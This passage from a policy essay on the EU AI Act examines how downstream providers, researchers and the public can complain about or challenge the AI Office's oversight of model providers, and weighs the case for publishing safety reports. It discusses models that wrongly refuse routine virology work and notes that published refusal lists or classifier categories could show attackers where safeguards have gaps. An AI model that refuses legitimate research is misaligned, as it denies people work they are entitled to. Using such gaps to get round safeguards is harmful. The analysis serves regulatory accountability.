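Article 89(2) of the Act gives downstream providers, which are companies that build AI systems on another firm's model, a formal right to complain. Help Net Security explains that a complainant must show that it qualifies and give reasons for suspecting an infringement of Articles 53 to 55. It should attach evidence if it can and email a signed form to the Office, so it cannot remain anonymous. A small firm may hesitate to accuse a supplier on which its whole product depends.

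The Office also has a complaints tool for the public, but according to Help Net Security, it covers only AI systems and excludes the duties of model providers under Articles 53 to 55. A member of the public with evidence that Larch tested its model badly therefore cannot use the tool to file a formal complaint. She can still write to the Office, but it has no duty to treat her letter as a complaint.

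A biologist whom the model wrongly refuses is in an even weaker position, because her complaint does not describe an infringement. She may have one indirect route if her institute has built software on Larch's model and so counts as a downstream provider. Article 53 requires Larch to give downstream providers enough information to understand the model's "capabilities and limitations". If Larch's documentation did not mention that the model refuses routine virology questions, the institute could argue that Larch had broken this duty. The Commission could then order Larch to improve the documentation, but that would not stop the refusals.

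Her best chance is usually to go to the company itself. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that organisations can apply to Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program if the safeguards hinder their biological research. Companies also sometimes change their rules. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut that model's biology blocks by about 85 per cent to reduce false positives. The company still barred dual-use work (research that could help or harm) such as virology and toxicology, so many of the scientists with the most reason to complain would have noticed little difference.

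### Who can go to court

Larch can challenge a fine because the decision is addressed to it. Other people can generally challenge an EU decision only if it concerns them directly and individually. Since the *Plaumann* judgment of 1963, "individually" has meant that the decision affects them because of something that sets them apart from everyone else. Nothing sets a virologist who says the Office was too lenient with Larch apart from thousands of other scientists, or a citizen who fears an attack apart from everyone else in Europe.

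If the Office does nothing, there may be no decision to challenge. A person can sue the Commission for failing to act, but only if it should have adopted a decision addressed to her. Downstream providers might have a better chance, because they can complain under Article 89(2). In competition law, companies can often challenge the rejection of their complaints, but Article 89(2) does not expressly require a decision, so it is unclear whether downstream providers could do the same.

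Outsiders can do little more in national courts. The Act allows consumer organisations to bring collective actions over infringements that harm consumers, but a virologist who uses a model at work does not count as a consumer.

Courts are much more likely to hear claims that the Office was too strict than that it was too lenient, because a provider has both the right to sue and a financial reason to do so.

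Requests for documents are the main exception. When the Commission refuses a request, it addresses the refusal to the applicant, so she can challenge it before the General Court, the EU's lower court. The judges can read the disputed document without showing it to her. If she wins, they annul the refusal and the Commission has to decide again, but it may refuse again with better reasons. Even if she gets the document, she has no right to make Larch lower its tier or narrow its filter.

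### The arguments over publishing more

Publishing more would let more biologists work on the problem. An outside virologist might notice in minutes that a category is missing or that a rule covers routine work. AI Lab Watch, for example, could criticise OpenAI's threshold only because OpenAI had published it.

Publication would also show whether the Office is doing its job. If every Report and every response to it stays secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the Office reads the documents carefully or files them unread.

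The case against publication is strongest for details that reveal a weakness. If Larch published its list of refused topics, an attacker could look for what was missing. Details that seem harmless separately can also help an attacker when combined. For example, a list of categories from one provider and success rates for each category from another could show an attacker where to begin. Larch also cannot take back a dangerous document once someone has copied it.

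Publication can also make companies less candid. A provider that expects its doubts to appear in the press may write fewer of them down, or avoid a test whose result would be embarrassing, which would leave the Office knowing less than before. Gauci wants regulators to see far more, but treats publication as a separate matter and accepts that it raises valid concerns about reverse engineering and competitive harm.

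These objections to publishing a pass mark on its own are weak, and they are just as weak for a sample size or for the rate at which a model refuses ordinary biology questions. A high refusal rate would embarrass Larch, but that is a poor reason to keep it secret.

### Publishing part of the evidence

The Office could publish its own conclusions about each provider without releasing the provider's documents. The European Medicines Agency similarly publishes an assessment of each medicine it evaluates, with commercially confidential information removed. For Larch, the Office might write that the biological tier was measurable, that the tests covered beginners but not experts, and that it had asked for a test on harmless questions. This would let outsiders judge the Office's reasoning as well as Larch's. The main danger is that Larch would advertise a favourable conclusion as official approval,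 which the Office does not give. The Office would also have to withhold any finding of a gap until Larch had closed it.

Publishing combined findings would be safer for individual companies. For example, the Office could report that four of ten providers had measured how often their models wrongly refuse biology questions. With so few providers, though, readers might guess which four. Some findings would also be unsafe even if the providers stayed anonymous. If the Office announced that two providers had overlooked the same category of hazard, an attacker could try all ten models.

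A log of removals would deal most directly with the weakness in Measure 10.2. Larch would list each thing it had taken out of its public summary, with the reason and the approximate length:

| Part of the Report | What Larch removed | Reason | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology test | Questions and answers | Effectiveness of safeguards | 14 pages |
| Virology test | Pass mark | Commercial | One number |
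| Output classifier | Threshold and categories | Effectiveness of safeguards | 2 pages |
| External evaluation | Opinion on the pass mark | Commercial | One paragraph |

A reader would learn nothing dangerous from this table but would know to ask about the second and fourth rows. An applicant could also request those two items by name under Regulation 1049/2001. The Office could check a few entries against the full Report, and Larch would need to write only one log per version. Gauci proposes that companies should have to show specific and proportionate harm from disclosure to regulators. The same rule would suit a public log, where the word "commercial" alone is not enough to justify hiding a single number.

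Companies could adopt such logs without waiting for a revised Code. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in redacted form in August, already has a section headed "Redaction scope and transparency". If Larch had accurately described a faulty rule and then lawfully redacted it, a log would show outsiders where the rule had been and let them ask whether the Office had read it, but it would not expose the fault.
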